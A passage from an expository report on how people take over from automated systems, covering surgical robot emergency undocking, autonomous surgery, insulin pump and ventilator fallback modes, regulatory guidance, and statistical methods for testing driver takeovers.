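| Declare | The surgeon says which arms to remove and which must stay, and the team repeats it | Someone removes the arm that is controlling the bleeding |
| Release and remove the instruments | Staff straighten each instrument, open its jaws and withdraw it | The instrument tears tissue |
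| Undock the arms | Staff detach the arms from the ports and move the robot away | The robot will not move because one arm is still attached |
| Open the patient | The surgeon or a trained assistant opens the abdomen and packs the wound | The instruments for open surgery are not ready |

A restart can take several minutes. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an operation on a live pig in which data on an experimental robot's state stopped arriving for 3.7 minutes. Only a software restart ended the interruption. A patient losing 200 ml of blood a minute would lose 740 ml in that time, about a seventh of an adult's supply. A restart therefore makes sense only if the patient is stable, and the team should prepare for open surgery while it runs.

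If the power fails, staff need manual tools. *Standardising robotic system setup* mentions a hexagonal key that opens an instrument's jaws and a lever that lets staff move the robot's cart without power. It also warns that the cart cannot drive away while any arm is attached to a port.

Much of this sequence follows *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026), which surveyed 52 members of robotic surgery teams in ten countries over four rounds. At least 80% of those who voted agreed on each of 37 statements. The statements distinguish a controlled undocking, in which the team has time to follow a sequence, from an uncontrolled one, in which the patient needs immediate access. In an uncontrolled undocking, the assistant may open the patient before the surgeon reaches the table, and the surgeon may skip a full scrub.

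The panel had the most trouble deciding when to remove the arm that is controlling the bleeding. The original proposal was to insert a new keyhole port before removing that arm, but only 66.7% agreed. Some pointed out that ordinary instruments fit through the robot's existing ports, and others that teams usually keep the arm in place until they have opened the patient. Under the final version, which the panel supported unanimously, the arm stays in place until the team can control the bleeding another way, either through a port or through open surgery.

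Ryan and colleagues put the statements in order themselves, without a vote, and nobody has tested the resulting sequence in use. A third of the panel had never experienced an emergency undocking. No panel member was primarily a scrub or circulating nurse, although circulating staff have to move the robot away. A hospital could reasonably use the statements to plan a drill, but it should check each step against the manual for its own robot.

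### How often robots interrupt operations

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) provides the largest set of figures here, though they are now old. It analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2000 and 2013. The surgical team restarted the robot in 3.1% of the reports, converted to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. These shares overlap because a team could try a restart and then convert.

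The consequences depended heavily on what had failed.

| Problem | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 24.8% |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 19.3% | 52.7% | 34.2% |
| Broken piece falling into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged instrument cover | 1,111 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

Faults that took away the surgeon's control or view led to conversion in more than half of the reports, while broken pieces rarely did. The true conversion rate for system errors is probably lower, because hospitals have little reason to report an error that a quick restart fixed.

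Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated how often operations go wrong by dividing the reports from 2007 to 2013 by the number of operations, since shares of reports cannot show this. They found 29.2 reported conversions per 100,000 operations in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, and 89.7 in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck surgery. Across both groups, about one operation in 3,100 had a reported conversion. These rates are minimums, because hospitals and manufacturers do not report every event and the calculation leaves out reports that did not name the type of surgery.

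Ryan and colleagues cite a conversion rate of about 1% for all causes, roughly 30 times higher. Most conversions probably have surgical causes, such as bleeding, though under-reporting may explain part of the gap.

Total reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while reported injuries and deaths stayed near 83. Either malfunctions became more common without harming more patients, or people reported more of the minor ones.

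Robots and surgical teams have changed a lot since 2013, so a hospital should not use these rates to predict its own. Ryan and colleagues say that the frequency of emergency undocking is still not well known. They propose that 20 hospitals record every case for two years. They would expect 16 cases in about 16,000 operations if the true rate were one in 1,000, and 160 if it were one in 100.

### What practice changes

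Undocking the robot is most urgent during a cardiac arrest, because chest compressions should begin within two minutes. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) staged arrests in real operating theatres with a mannequin attached to a robot. Six teams handled the emergency without preparation, then repeated it the same day after a debriefing and an introduction to a flowchart. Staff faced it again without warning three to five months later, in partly different teams.

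| Average time | First attempt | Same day, after training | Three to five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the arrest to the start of undocking | 18.5 s | 12.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Undocking | 29.7 s | 30.0 s | 33.0 s |
| From the arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 s | 46.8 s | 31.8 s |

With training, the teams saved time by starting to undock sooner and wasting less time afterwards, but the undocking was no faster. On the first attempt, only two of the six teams turned on the lights, which staff keep off during robotic surgery, and only two called for help from outside the room. By the last attempt, all six turned on the lights and five called for help.

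In the last round, three teams also began compressions while up to two arms were still attached, so the total is shorter than the two stages above it combined. They used Medtronic's Hugo robot, which took 41.0 seconds to undock on average, compared with 20.8 for the da Vinci. Starting compressions early made up for the slower undocking. The instruments were already out, but Hübler and colleagues still recommend waiting until the robot is clear, because that is easier for staff to verify than whether an instrument has been left inside. Their rule is safer for a team that has not practised, though it could delay compressions by up to half a minute.

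Training has a similar benefit in bleeding emergencies. *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) timed 21 gynaecologists and trainees from recognising an injured vessel to opening the patient. Their average time fell from 139 to 89 seconds after a four-week course. People playing the other staff followed the surgeon's orders, so the result reflects the surgeon's leadership more than the team's skill. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulated conversions in which practice cut the time by 55.2%. Problems with the sequence of tasks accounted for 70% of the errors, so the lack of a vote on the order of Ryan's steps is a serious gap.

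Neither Hübler's nor Ballas's experiment had a comparison group that repeated the exercise without teaching, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. Undocking is also easier on a mannequin because there is no real tissue to protect. In routine operations on patients, the staff in Hübler's experiment had taken 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock a Hugo, though they were not hurrying.

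### When the surgeon is in another city

In remote surgery, the surgeon controls the robot from outside the operating room. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. If the connection fails during such an operation, the robot's arms should stop and hold their position, because the last command received may have been only the start of a movement. The arms cannot treat a bleeding vessel while stopped, so the local team must be able to take over.

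The usual rules for undocking assume that the surgeon is in the room. In Ryan's survey, 97.6% of respondents agreed that in an uncontrolled undocking, bedside staff should wait for the console surgeon's explicit instruction before they start removing instruments. A remote surgeon who loses the connection may be unable to give that instruction. A remote operation therefore needs a rule, agreed beforehand, that puts a named local surgeon in charge after a set time without a connection, or immediately if the patient is bleeding. A separate telephone line would help, but the rule should work without one.

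The local surgeon also has a harder job than a console surgeon who walks over to the table. They have been watching someone else operate, perhaps for hours, and can lose track of the operation. They should be scrubbed and follow the operation on a screen, and the remote surgeon should tell them about each new step. A second console in the local theatre would let them continue with the robot if the connection failed but the robot still worked.

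When the connection returns, the remote surgeon should not regain control automatically. Their hand controllers may have moved, and the local team may have changed something inside the patient. The remote and local surgeons should agree on the transfer aloud, as pilots do when handing over the controls.

Remote surgery appeals most to hospitals that lack a specialist, which are also the least able to supply a substitute. If no local surgeon can finish the operation or at least make the patient safe, the patient has no adequate fallback.

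### Levels of surgical autonomy

When a robot performs part of an operation by itself, the handover is different because the surgeon takes over a task they have only been watching. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Surgical level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
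|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | Plans and performs a series of tasks under supervision | 0 | None |
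| 5 | Performs a whole operation without a surgeon | 0 | None |

These surgical levels do not match the levels for cars. A surgeon using TSolution One has to watch the cutting tool throughout, so their role is closer to that of a Level 2 driver than a Level 3 user, who can watch a film. Researchers also disagree about the surgical levels, and *Surgery 4.0* rates bone milling as Level 4. What the surgeon must watch for and how quickly they must act are therefore more useful for assessing a robot than its level.

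Bone is rigid, so a robot can follow a plan the surgeon approved in advance. This is harder in soft tissue, which moves, stretches and bleeds. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) notes that autonomous robotic surgery remains largely confined to academic research.

### A robot that corrects its own mistakes

Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical built a system that performs one phase of a gallbladder removal, closing the duct and the artery with clips and cutting them. *SRT-H* (2025) reports that the system completed this phase on all eight pig gallbladders in the experiments. The organs were outside the body, and none had been used in training.

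One AI model processes the video and produces a short instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and another turns the instruction into movement. The first model also determines whether the robot should continue the task or correct a mistake. In one case, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the model redirected it to one. In others, the robot missed the tissue it was supposed to grasp or overshot the place for a clip, then recovered.

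The system learned to do this from demonstrations in which people deliberately started with the instruments in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the full training set, which has more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders.

In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, people still helped the robot with routine work. It paused for someone to load each clip and to swap the clip applier for scissors. A person could also correct it by speaking. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

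Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot also worked in a test with red dye simulating blood. For the training data, people had separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue and excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy. A surgeon supervising a real operation would need to be ready for those cases.

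Constant self-correction can also hide a developing failure from whoever is supervising, as Bainbridge warned. The first model decides every three seconds whether to continue or correct, and is right 95% of the time, so it would make about five wrong choices in five minutes. Most would do no harm if the next choice corrected them. The console should show how often the robot is correcting itself, and a sudden increase should prompt the surgeon to prepare to take over.

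### From organs to live animals

Yee and colleagues went further by testing a robot on live rabbits. It had learned appendix removal from 849 recordings of surgery with ordinary hand-held instruments. The surgeon positioned the robot's instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to select the phase it would perform. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

The robot completed three of the four operations, working for 15 to 34 seconds in each without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and a safety controller stopped it before the learned software could act. The team finished that operation by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of monitoring. Recovery was easy because the robot had not yet touched any tissue. The experiment provides no takeover times.

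People sometimes moved the instruments less gently than the software did. The instruments should pivot around the port without pushing it sideways. Under the software's control they never strayed more than 0.84 mm, and every reading above the 5 mm safety limit that day came while a person was controlling the arms. People may have been doing the more awkward movements, but the readings are a reason to keep such limits active after a person takes over.

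### What a surgeon would need to know

Suppose a robot is holding the gallbladder with one arm and placing a clip with another when it signals for help. The surgeon needs to know where both instruments are, including any part outside the camera's view. The surgeon's hand controllers will probably not match the instruments' positions, so the system must measure the surgeon's movements from where the instruments already are. Otherwise the instruments could jump as soon as the surgeon takes control.

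The surgeon also needs to know how hard each instrument is gripping or pulling. If they take over with their fingers apart, the jaws might open and release a vessel. The robot should therefore keep its grip until the surgeon's fingers match it. Sensors in the tools can measure force, but *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) reports that attempts to reproduce it in the surgeon's hands lack accuracy and that users often dislike them. A simple on-screen display of force may be enough for a takeover.

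A surgeon who knows the current step also knows what is already done, such as how many clips are in place. Software can be poor at recognising the step. In the rabbit experiment, its estimate of the phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, which is why the surgeon had to press a key. A list of completed actions would be more dependable than a guess based on video.

The surgeon needs to know the robot's next intended action because they may have to stop it before it happens. SRT-H already produces its plan in words, so a console could show "next: cut left tube" while the robot pauses briefly before cutting. *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that identifies failures and explains them to a human supervisor, though the researchers tested it on a training exercise with pegs and rings.

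Some researchers propose sharing control between surgeon and robot instead of switching it from one to the other. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes an approach that adjusts each one's share according to how certain the system is. As with steering help that fades out, the surgeon could find it hard to predict what a hand movement will do. If the robot is holding a blood vessel, it would be simpler to transfer one arm at a time and leave the holding arm until last.

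### The missing experiment

Few experiments appear to measure surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, usually by moving the camera. All the studies used simulations, artificial models or tissue outside the body, and they mostly measured workload and task time. Battaglia and colleagues found no research on how autonomy affects patients' outcomes.

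Work on other robots suggests that experience will affect when a surgical team steps in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices intervened at significantly different times from more experienced operators. Familiarity with a robot can lead people to give it longer to solve a problem by itself. Waiting is useful when a robot is stuck near a wall, but it could be dangerous when a surgical robot is closing a clip on the wrong duct.

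A useful experiment would have surgeons supervise a robot like SRT-H on animal organs with artificial blood flow. After 5 or 40 minutes, the robot would either stop and request a takeover or aim a clip at the wrong tube without warning. Half the surgeons would see the robot's next action on the screen and half would not. Researchers would measure the takeover time, the time until the instruments moved steadily and any damage to the tissue. They would also ask each surgeon which step the robot had reached. Another group would operate the robot themselves throughout and face the same request or misdirected clip, to show how much worse surgeons respond when they have been watching instead of operating.

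Each surgeon should face only one silent failure, because after the first they would be looking for another. If 60% of surgeons stopped the wrong clip without the display and 85% did so with it, an experiment would need about 46 surgeons in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several hospitals would have to take part, but they could run the experiment before any patient depended on the result.

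## Handing treatment back from automatic medical devices

When an automatic insulin pump stops adjusting its dose, the person who has to take over may be asleep, unwell or a young child, unlike the trained team standing beside the patient when a surgical robot stops. But the pump can usually return to a preset dose, which gives people far more time to take over than a driver has.

### How the loop works and how it breaks

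A closed-loop device has a sensor, an algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the treatment. In an insulin system for type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose. The algorithm compares the estimate with a target and calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The system repeats this cycle every five minutes.

The first automated insulin delivery system on sale was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2017, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. It adjusted only basal insulin, the background supply the body needs all day. Users still had to enter the carbohydrate in each meal so that the pump could add a larger dose, called a bolus. They also had to prick a finger every 12 hours to calibrate the sensor, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*.

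The 670G returned users to Manual Mode if it lost the sensor's signal, the sensor expired or failed an integrity check, the user missed a calibration, glucose stayed too high or too low, or the pump had trouble delivering insulin. In Manual Mode, the pump delivered basal insulin at preset rates and the user decided the rest.

Deciding which readings are implausible is difficult because good sensors are often wrong. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019) compared the sensor with blood tests and found that about 15% of its readings differed by more than the usual limit of roughly 20%. As with a car's monitor, a strict check would cause needless exits from automatic mode, while a lax one would let the pump calculate doses from bad readings.

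The preset dose does not protect the patient equally well in every case.

| What went wrong | Effect of the preset dose | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor has stopped or needs calibration | Background insulin continues, without adjustment | Test glucose by finger prick and restore the sensor |
| Glucose has stayed high for hours | Background insulin continues but may be too little | Look for a missed meal dose or a blocked tube, and correct the glucose |
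| The tube is blocked | None, because insulin does not reach the body | Replace the tube and, if necessary, inject insulin |

The last case is the most urgent because, without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) within hours.

### How often users had to take over

Forlenza's trial followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 who used the 670G at home for three months. They left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week. Most exits followed prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration.

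The typical child spent 80.6% of the time in automatic mode, which leaves about 4.7 hours a day without it. If exits accounted for all of that time, each lasted between five and six hours. This is a rough estimate, but it is far longer than a ten-second handover on a motorway.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using its algorithm within three to six months. In one group of adults, 31% never switched it on. Their reasons included the cost and supply of equipment, frustration with the technology, discomfort, and more work than they expected.

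*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, whose average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months. Ten of them eventually stopped using it. Exits from automatic mode are only one of several causes, but users have good reason to switch off a device that hands back control almost every day.

### Fewer exits, larger handovers

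Medtronic designed the next algorithm, sold in the MiniMed 780G, to reduce exits from automatic mode. It gives correction doses automatically, so it can treat some of the high glucose that the 670G left to the user. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2022), Carlson, Sherr and colleagues tested it on 157 people aged 14 to 75. Participants averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode.

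The most common causes of leaving automatic mode were users switching it off, missed calibrations and expired sensors. In the last two cases, the pump first delivered a fixed "safe basal" rate for a limited time, and left automatic mode only when nobody fixed the problem. This period works like a car's time budget, except that treatment continues after it ends.

The fall from 5.8 exits to 1.2 overstates the improvement, because the first trial tested children and the second mostly adults. Adolescents in the second trial had 1.6 exits. The FLAIR trial offers a fairer comparison, because its 113 adolescents and young adults used both algorithms. The newer algorithm produced fewer alerts, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, and raised the time users spent in the target glucose range from 63% to 67%.

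More recent data from 1,341 Italian children on the 780G show how much they now depend on it. *Achieving Glycemic Targets in and out‐of‐School* gives no exit rate, but reports that on school days glucose was in range 73.4% of the time and the algorithm controlled 62.6% of the children's insulin, including the 21.4% that it gave as automatic corrections. Handovers have become rarer, but each one leaves more for the person to do, because a child who returns to manual mode keeps the preset basal insulin but loses the automatic corrections, which average about nine units a day.

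### How safe the preset dose is

Before the 670G trial began, the same children used the pump in Manual Mode for two weeks.

| | Manual Mode | With automation available |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 56.2% | 65.0% |
| Time at or below 70 mg/dL | 4.7%, or 68 minutes a day | 3.0%, or 43 minutes a day |
| Severe high glucose, per 100 days | 0.89 episodes | 0.71 episodes |

Manual treatment was worse than automated treatment, but not immediately dangerous for families who were paying attention. Their children normally had a working sensor throughout, whereas a family whose sensor has failed loses the glucose readings along with the automation.

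The preset rate can also be wrong. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* says that all existing closed-loop insulin systems fall back on this rate after a system failure, and that a badly set rate could leave glucose too high or too low. Working automation can compensate for such an error, so people may not notice it until the automation fails.

Suppose an insulin pump's preset rate is 0.3 units an hour too high for someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. Over six hours of sleep, they would receive 1.8 extra units, enough to lower their glucose by 90 mg/dL once the insulin has taken full effect. If they went to bed at 140 mg/dL, their glucose would fall to 50, which can cause confusion. A further fall can cause seizures or unconsciousness.

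In manual mode, the 670G could suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose, but only with a working sensor. *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems* describes several variants of manual mode in the later 770G. A parent woken at 3 a.m. therefore needs to know both that the pump is in manual mode and whether the low-glucose protection is still active. Clinics should also compare the preset insulin rate with what the algorithm has been delivering, and update it before the automation fails.

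### What the FDA and the IEC ask of designers

Two documents set out how such devices should fail. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance and is not legally binding. IEC 60601-1-10 is an International Electrotechnical Commission standard whose most recent amendment is IEC (2020). Johner Institute's *closed loop systems* summarises the standard's clause on alarms.

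| Subject | FDA guidance | IEC 60601-1-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback mode | Must not get in the way of a user taking over; should allow for reaction time and training | The manufacturer specifies it |
| Alarms | Warn of hazards; the display should also show when the device is nearing its limits | Required if the device needs a fallback |
| Display | Current mode, why it changed and how to intervene | Current target, output and measured value |
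| Records | Mode changes and user interventions | Target, output and measured value |
| People | Tests showing that users can respond to faults | A description of the intended use, summarised in the instructions |

The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected. The pump can continue at a preset rate while it alerts the user. It should show how much drug it has given, the patient's recent vital signs, why it changed modes, and how to fix the problem.

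The guidance also says that before automatic treatment resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. If a parent has injected two units of insulin by syringe and the dose has not been entered, the algorithm could give a second dose for the same high glucose.

The FDA's most demanding recommendation concerns devices that rely on a person to notice danger and step in. The manufacturer should provide test results showing that relying on a person is safe enough. Simulated tests may not reveal how people behave once they trust the automation, so the FDA suggests that some devices may need testing in real use. It also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency during practice.

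The guidance has no equivalent of the ten-second minimum for cars. A single figure would make little sense for devices that control anything from oxygen to body temperature, but without one, each manufacturer has to justify its own. A revision could make the standard more specific, and the original edition, IEC (2007), has been due for one since January 2026.

### A ventilator and a busy nurse

In intensive care, a ventilator can adjust the oxygen it supplies to keep the patient's blood oxygen at a target. The nurse is awake, trained and nearby, but may be looking after another patient. The nurse also has less time to take over than with insulin, because a lack of oxygen can cause serious harm within minutes.

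Suppose the patient's lungs get worse overnight. The ventilator gradually raises the oxygen from 30% to 80%, so blood oxygen stays at 94% and the monitor's alarm never sounds. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would have noticed how much more the patient needed. The FDA warns of this hidden failure, which Bainbridge described in industrial plants. The agency recommends that devices show past treatment as well as the current dose, and alert the user if delivery stays at its maximum without reaching the target.

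Anaesthesia has a similar weakness. A machine can adjust the anaesthetic dose using the brain's electrical activity, but the surgeon's electrical cutting tools can interfere with that signal. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of devices that control blood pressure, warns against combining a complex algorithm with a poor signal. A preset dose can cover a short interruption, but the patient may need a different dose as soon as the surgeon makes the next cut.

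When a device needs help, its alarm also has to compete with others for staff attention. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded monitor alarms in five American intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible ones per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue.

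Missed alarms can be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and patients died in 80 of them. Staff could not hear some of the alarms and had switched others off, so alarm fatigue does not explain all of the events. These figures are not specifically about closed-loop devices, so it is unclear how often nurses miss an alert to take over from one.

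*Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* proposes that a device giving fluids should alert the clinician much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. Unlike a pilot at the controls, though, a nurse may be at another patient's bedside, so an alert that nobody answers within a set time should go to a second person.

### Nights and untrained carers

In Carlson's trial, about a quarter of exits happened overnight. If "overnight" means midnight to 6 a.m., the hours the trial counted as night-time, exits were about as frequent at night as during the day. An average user would have an overnight exit roughly every three weeks.

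The trial recorded no severe low glucose or ketoacidosis in 14,134 days of use. Those days included about 2,400 exits from automatic mode, about 600 of them at night. If exits are independent, 600 night exits without serious harm are consistent with a true risk as high as one in 200 per exit. A population of 100,000 users would have about 1.5 million night exits a year, so the number of serious events could be anywhere from zero to almost 8,000.

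The trial also left out the people most at risk. It excluded anyone who could not feel when their glucose was low, and required a caregiver to be in the same building at night. Forlenza's trial required an adult to be with each child. Neither trial can show what happens when someone who lives alone sleeps through the alert.

People often sleep through alerts. Buckingham and colleagues (2005) watched young people with diabetes overnight and found that they woke to only 29% of individual alarms, but in 66% of episodes with repeated alarms. They woke in every episode in which a test confirmed low glucose. The glucose monitor in that study is long obsolete, and nobody seems to have measured how long people take to respond when a current pump leaves automatic mode at night.

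Even less is known about untrained carers. Both trials trained their participants, but a grandparent, babysitter or supply teacher may have had only five minutes of instruction. The Italian children's glucose was as well controlled on school days as on other days. This is encouraging about routine care, but it does not show who took over when the device left automatic mode.

The FDA wants people in usability tests to have the same training as real users, which for a babysitter may be none. Manufacturers could give untrained participants a pump that has just left automatic mode and see whether they can tell if the child is still receiving insulin. If they can't, the screen should show a message such as "Background insulin is still running. Test glucose now and call a parent."

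## Testing a handover before release

A manufacturer could test how babysitters handle an insulin pump in an office, without a patient or insulin. Testing how a driver responds to a fault at 130 km/h is harder, because the most realistic test would put people in danger. Developers therefore combine several methods, each of which leaves out something that matters in a real handover.

### What each method can show

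| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis, which traces the effects of each possible failure on paper | Which failures would need a person, and how much time that person would have | Whether people respond as the designer expects |
| Simulator | How people respond to a dangerous failure, repeated exactly for each of them | How they respond to real danger, or after months without a request |
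| Test track | How people handle a real car that brakes, leans and drifts | How they cope with real traffic, or when they aren't expecting a test |
| Supervised road trial | How often the system requests help in ordinary traffic and weather | How an ordinary owner would respond, or what happens in rare failures |
| Clinical simulation | Whether a team can find its tools, move the robot and divide up the work | How living tissue responds, or whether patients do better |

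Desk analysis should come first, because it produces the list of failures to test. It can't replace the other methods, because people are unlikely to predict on paper mistakes like the one in Hübler's experiment, where four of six surgical teams forgot to turn on the lights during a cardiac arrest.

Simulator tests can overestimate or underestimate how long people take to respond. Drivers in Eriksson's study were slower in a simulator than in a real car, but extra practice makes participants faster. A developer can't correct for both effects with a fixed factor. It would be better to repeat two or three of the simulator scenarios on a test track and check whether the slowest responses are similar to those in the simulator.

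Road trials are the best way to find situations that nobody thought to simulate, but they are a poor test of takeovers because the person in the seat is usually a trained safety driver whose job is to watch the road.

### Ten ways to time one takeover

Even with the right method, two laboratories can report different times for the same takeover because they define its end differently. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, reviews 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and lists ten definitions of the moment when takeover time ends. The steering threshold ranges from 0.25 to 10 degrees, and the brake threshold from 0.036% to 10% of the pedal's travel.

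Suppose a driver starts to turn the wheel two seconds after the request, at 10 degrees a second. The takeover time is 2.03 seconds with the lowest steering threshold, 2.2 seconds with the common threshold of 2 degrees, and 3.0 seconds with the highest. The lowest and highest thresholds give times almost a second apart, a larger difference than between the best and worst alerts in Yoon's experiment. Under the highest threshold, a driver who steers gently around an obstacle and never turns the wheel more than 6 degrees would not count as having taken over.

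Many experimenters use a different end point. In 30 of the papers, they stopped timing when the driver switched off the automation, for example by pressing a button, and in 25 they stopped at the first manoeuvre. They also name these intervals inconsistently. One team used "reaction time" for the interval before the manoeuvre began, and another used it for the time until the driver's hands were on the wheel.

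Measures of quality vary even more. The most common, the spread of the car's position around the centre of its lane, appeared in 19 of the 71 papers. Seventeen used the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value reached by the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car approaches it. At 120 km/h, a car 100 metres from a stationary vehicle has a time to collision of three seconds.

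Each of these measures suits some situations and not others. A driver who deliberately changes lane to avoid a crash will have a large spread of lane positions, and would score worse on that measure than one who stayed in lane and hit the obstacle. Minimum time to collision depends partly on the time budget, so a driver given five seconds can't score six, however well they drive.

### A set of measures

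The framework that Cao and colleagues propose covers only objective measures. It includes collisions and several measures of where drivers look, but it leaves out a count of drivers who never respond and questions about what drivers understood, both of which a designer needs. The table gives a fuller set of measures, with results for an imaginary driver who has ten seconds to respond to a closed lane.

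| Aspect | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Time from the request to the first look at the road | 0.8 s |
| Response | Takeover time, ending at 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel, whichever comes first | 2.9 s |
| Control | Minimum time to collision before the manoeuvre ends | 3.1 s |
| Control | Furthest unintended distance outside the lane | 0.2 m |
| Control | Hardest braking | 4.5 m/s² |
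| Control | Time from the first input until steering and speed settle | 9 s |
| Awareness | Correct answers about nearby traffic when the simulator stops without warning | 3 of 5 |
| Failure to respond | No deliberate input before the time budget ends | No |

This driver responded quickly and avoided the obstacle, but missed two of five facts about the traffic. The obstacle may have been easy to avoid. The questions should concern the current scene, such as whether there is a car in the next lane. Stopping the simulator ends the drive, so experimenters should ask a separate, randomly chosen group these questions.

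Experimenters should separately report how many drivers never respond, and count them as the slowest when calculating percentiles. If three of 40 drivers never respond, the average response time for the other 37 may look excellent, but the 95th percentile would be "no response", which fairly describes how the system serves its slowest users. Publishing the raw steering and pedal recordings would let other researchers apply their own thresholds.

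### How many trials are enough

Now suppose that all 40 drivers respond. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 40 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.072, or about 7%.

A system that fails one driver in 14 could therefore pass a reasonably large test. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

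| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials if there are no failures, about 470 if there is one, and about 630 if there are two. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of trials and decide in advance how many failures to accept.

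The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testing 30 people ten times each gives much less information than 300 independent trials would, because someone who misses one request is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.1, the 300 trials would give about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate would be nearly 2%. Repeated trials also give people practice, so each person's first request is the most informative.

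Running 30,000 one-hour sessions on one simulator would take 15 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Road trials are even slower. If a car truly needs help once every 10,000 km, as in the earlier example of false alarms, observing 300 real requests takes three million kilometres of driving. At that rate, the Arcfox fleet in Beijing, which drove just over 150,000 km, would have had about 15.

A computer could simulate 30,000 drivers overnight, but the programmer would have to choose how often they respond late. As the dense-traffic example showed, the number of very slow drivers depends heavily on the distribution the programmer assumes. The simulation is useful for testing how the car handles a late response, but it can't show how often real drivers respond late.

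A more practical way to reach 1 in 10,000 is to test the driver and the car's own fallback separately. If 300 trials show that fewer than 1% of drivers fail to respond, and 300 more show that the car fails to stop safely in fewer than 1% of those cases, the combined rate is below

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The stopping tests need no volunteers, so a developer can run many more of them. But multiplying the failure rates for takeover and stopping is valid only if the two failures are independent. An electrical fault could block the takeover request and weaken the brakes at the same time, and dense fog could confuse the driver and hide a stationary lorry from the car. Developers have to look for these common causes by desk analysis and then test them directly.

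### The Boeing 737 MAX

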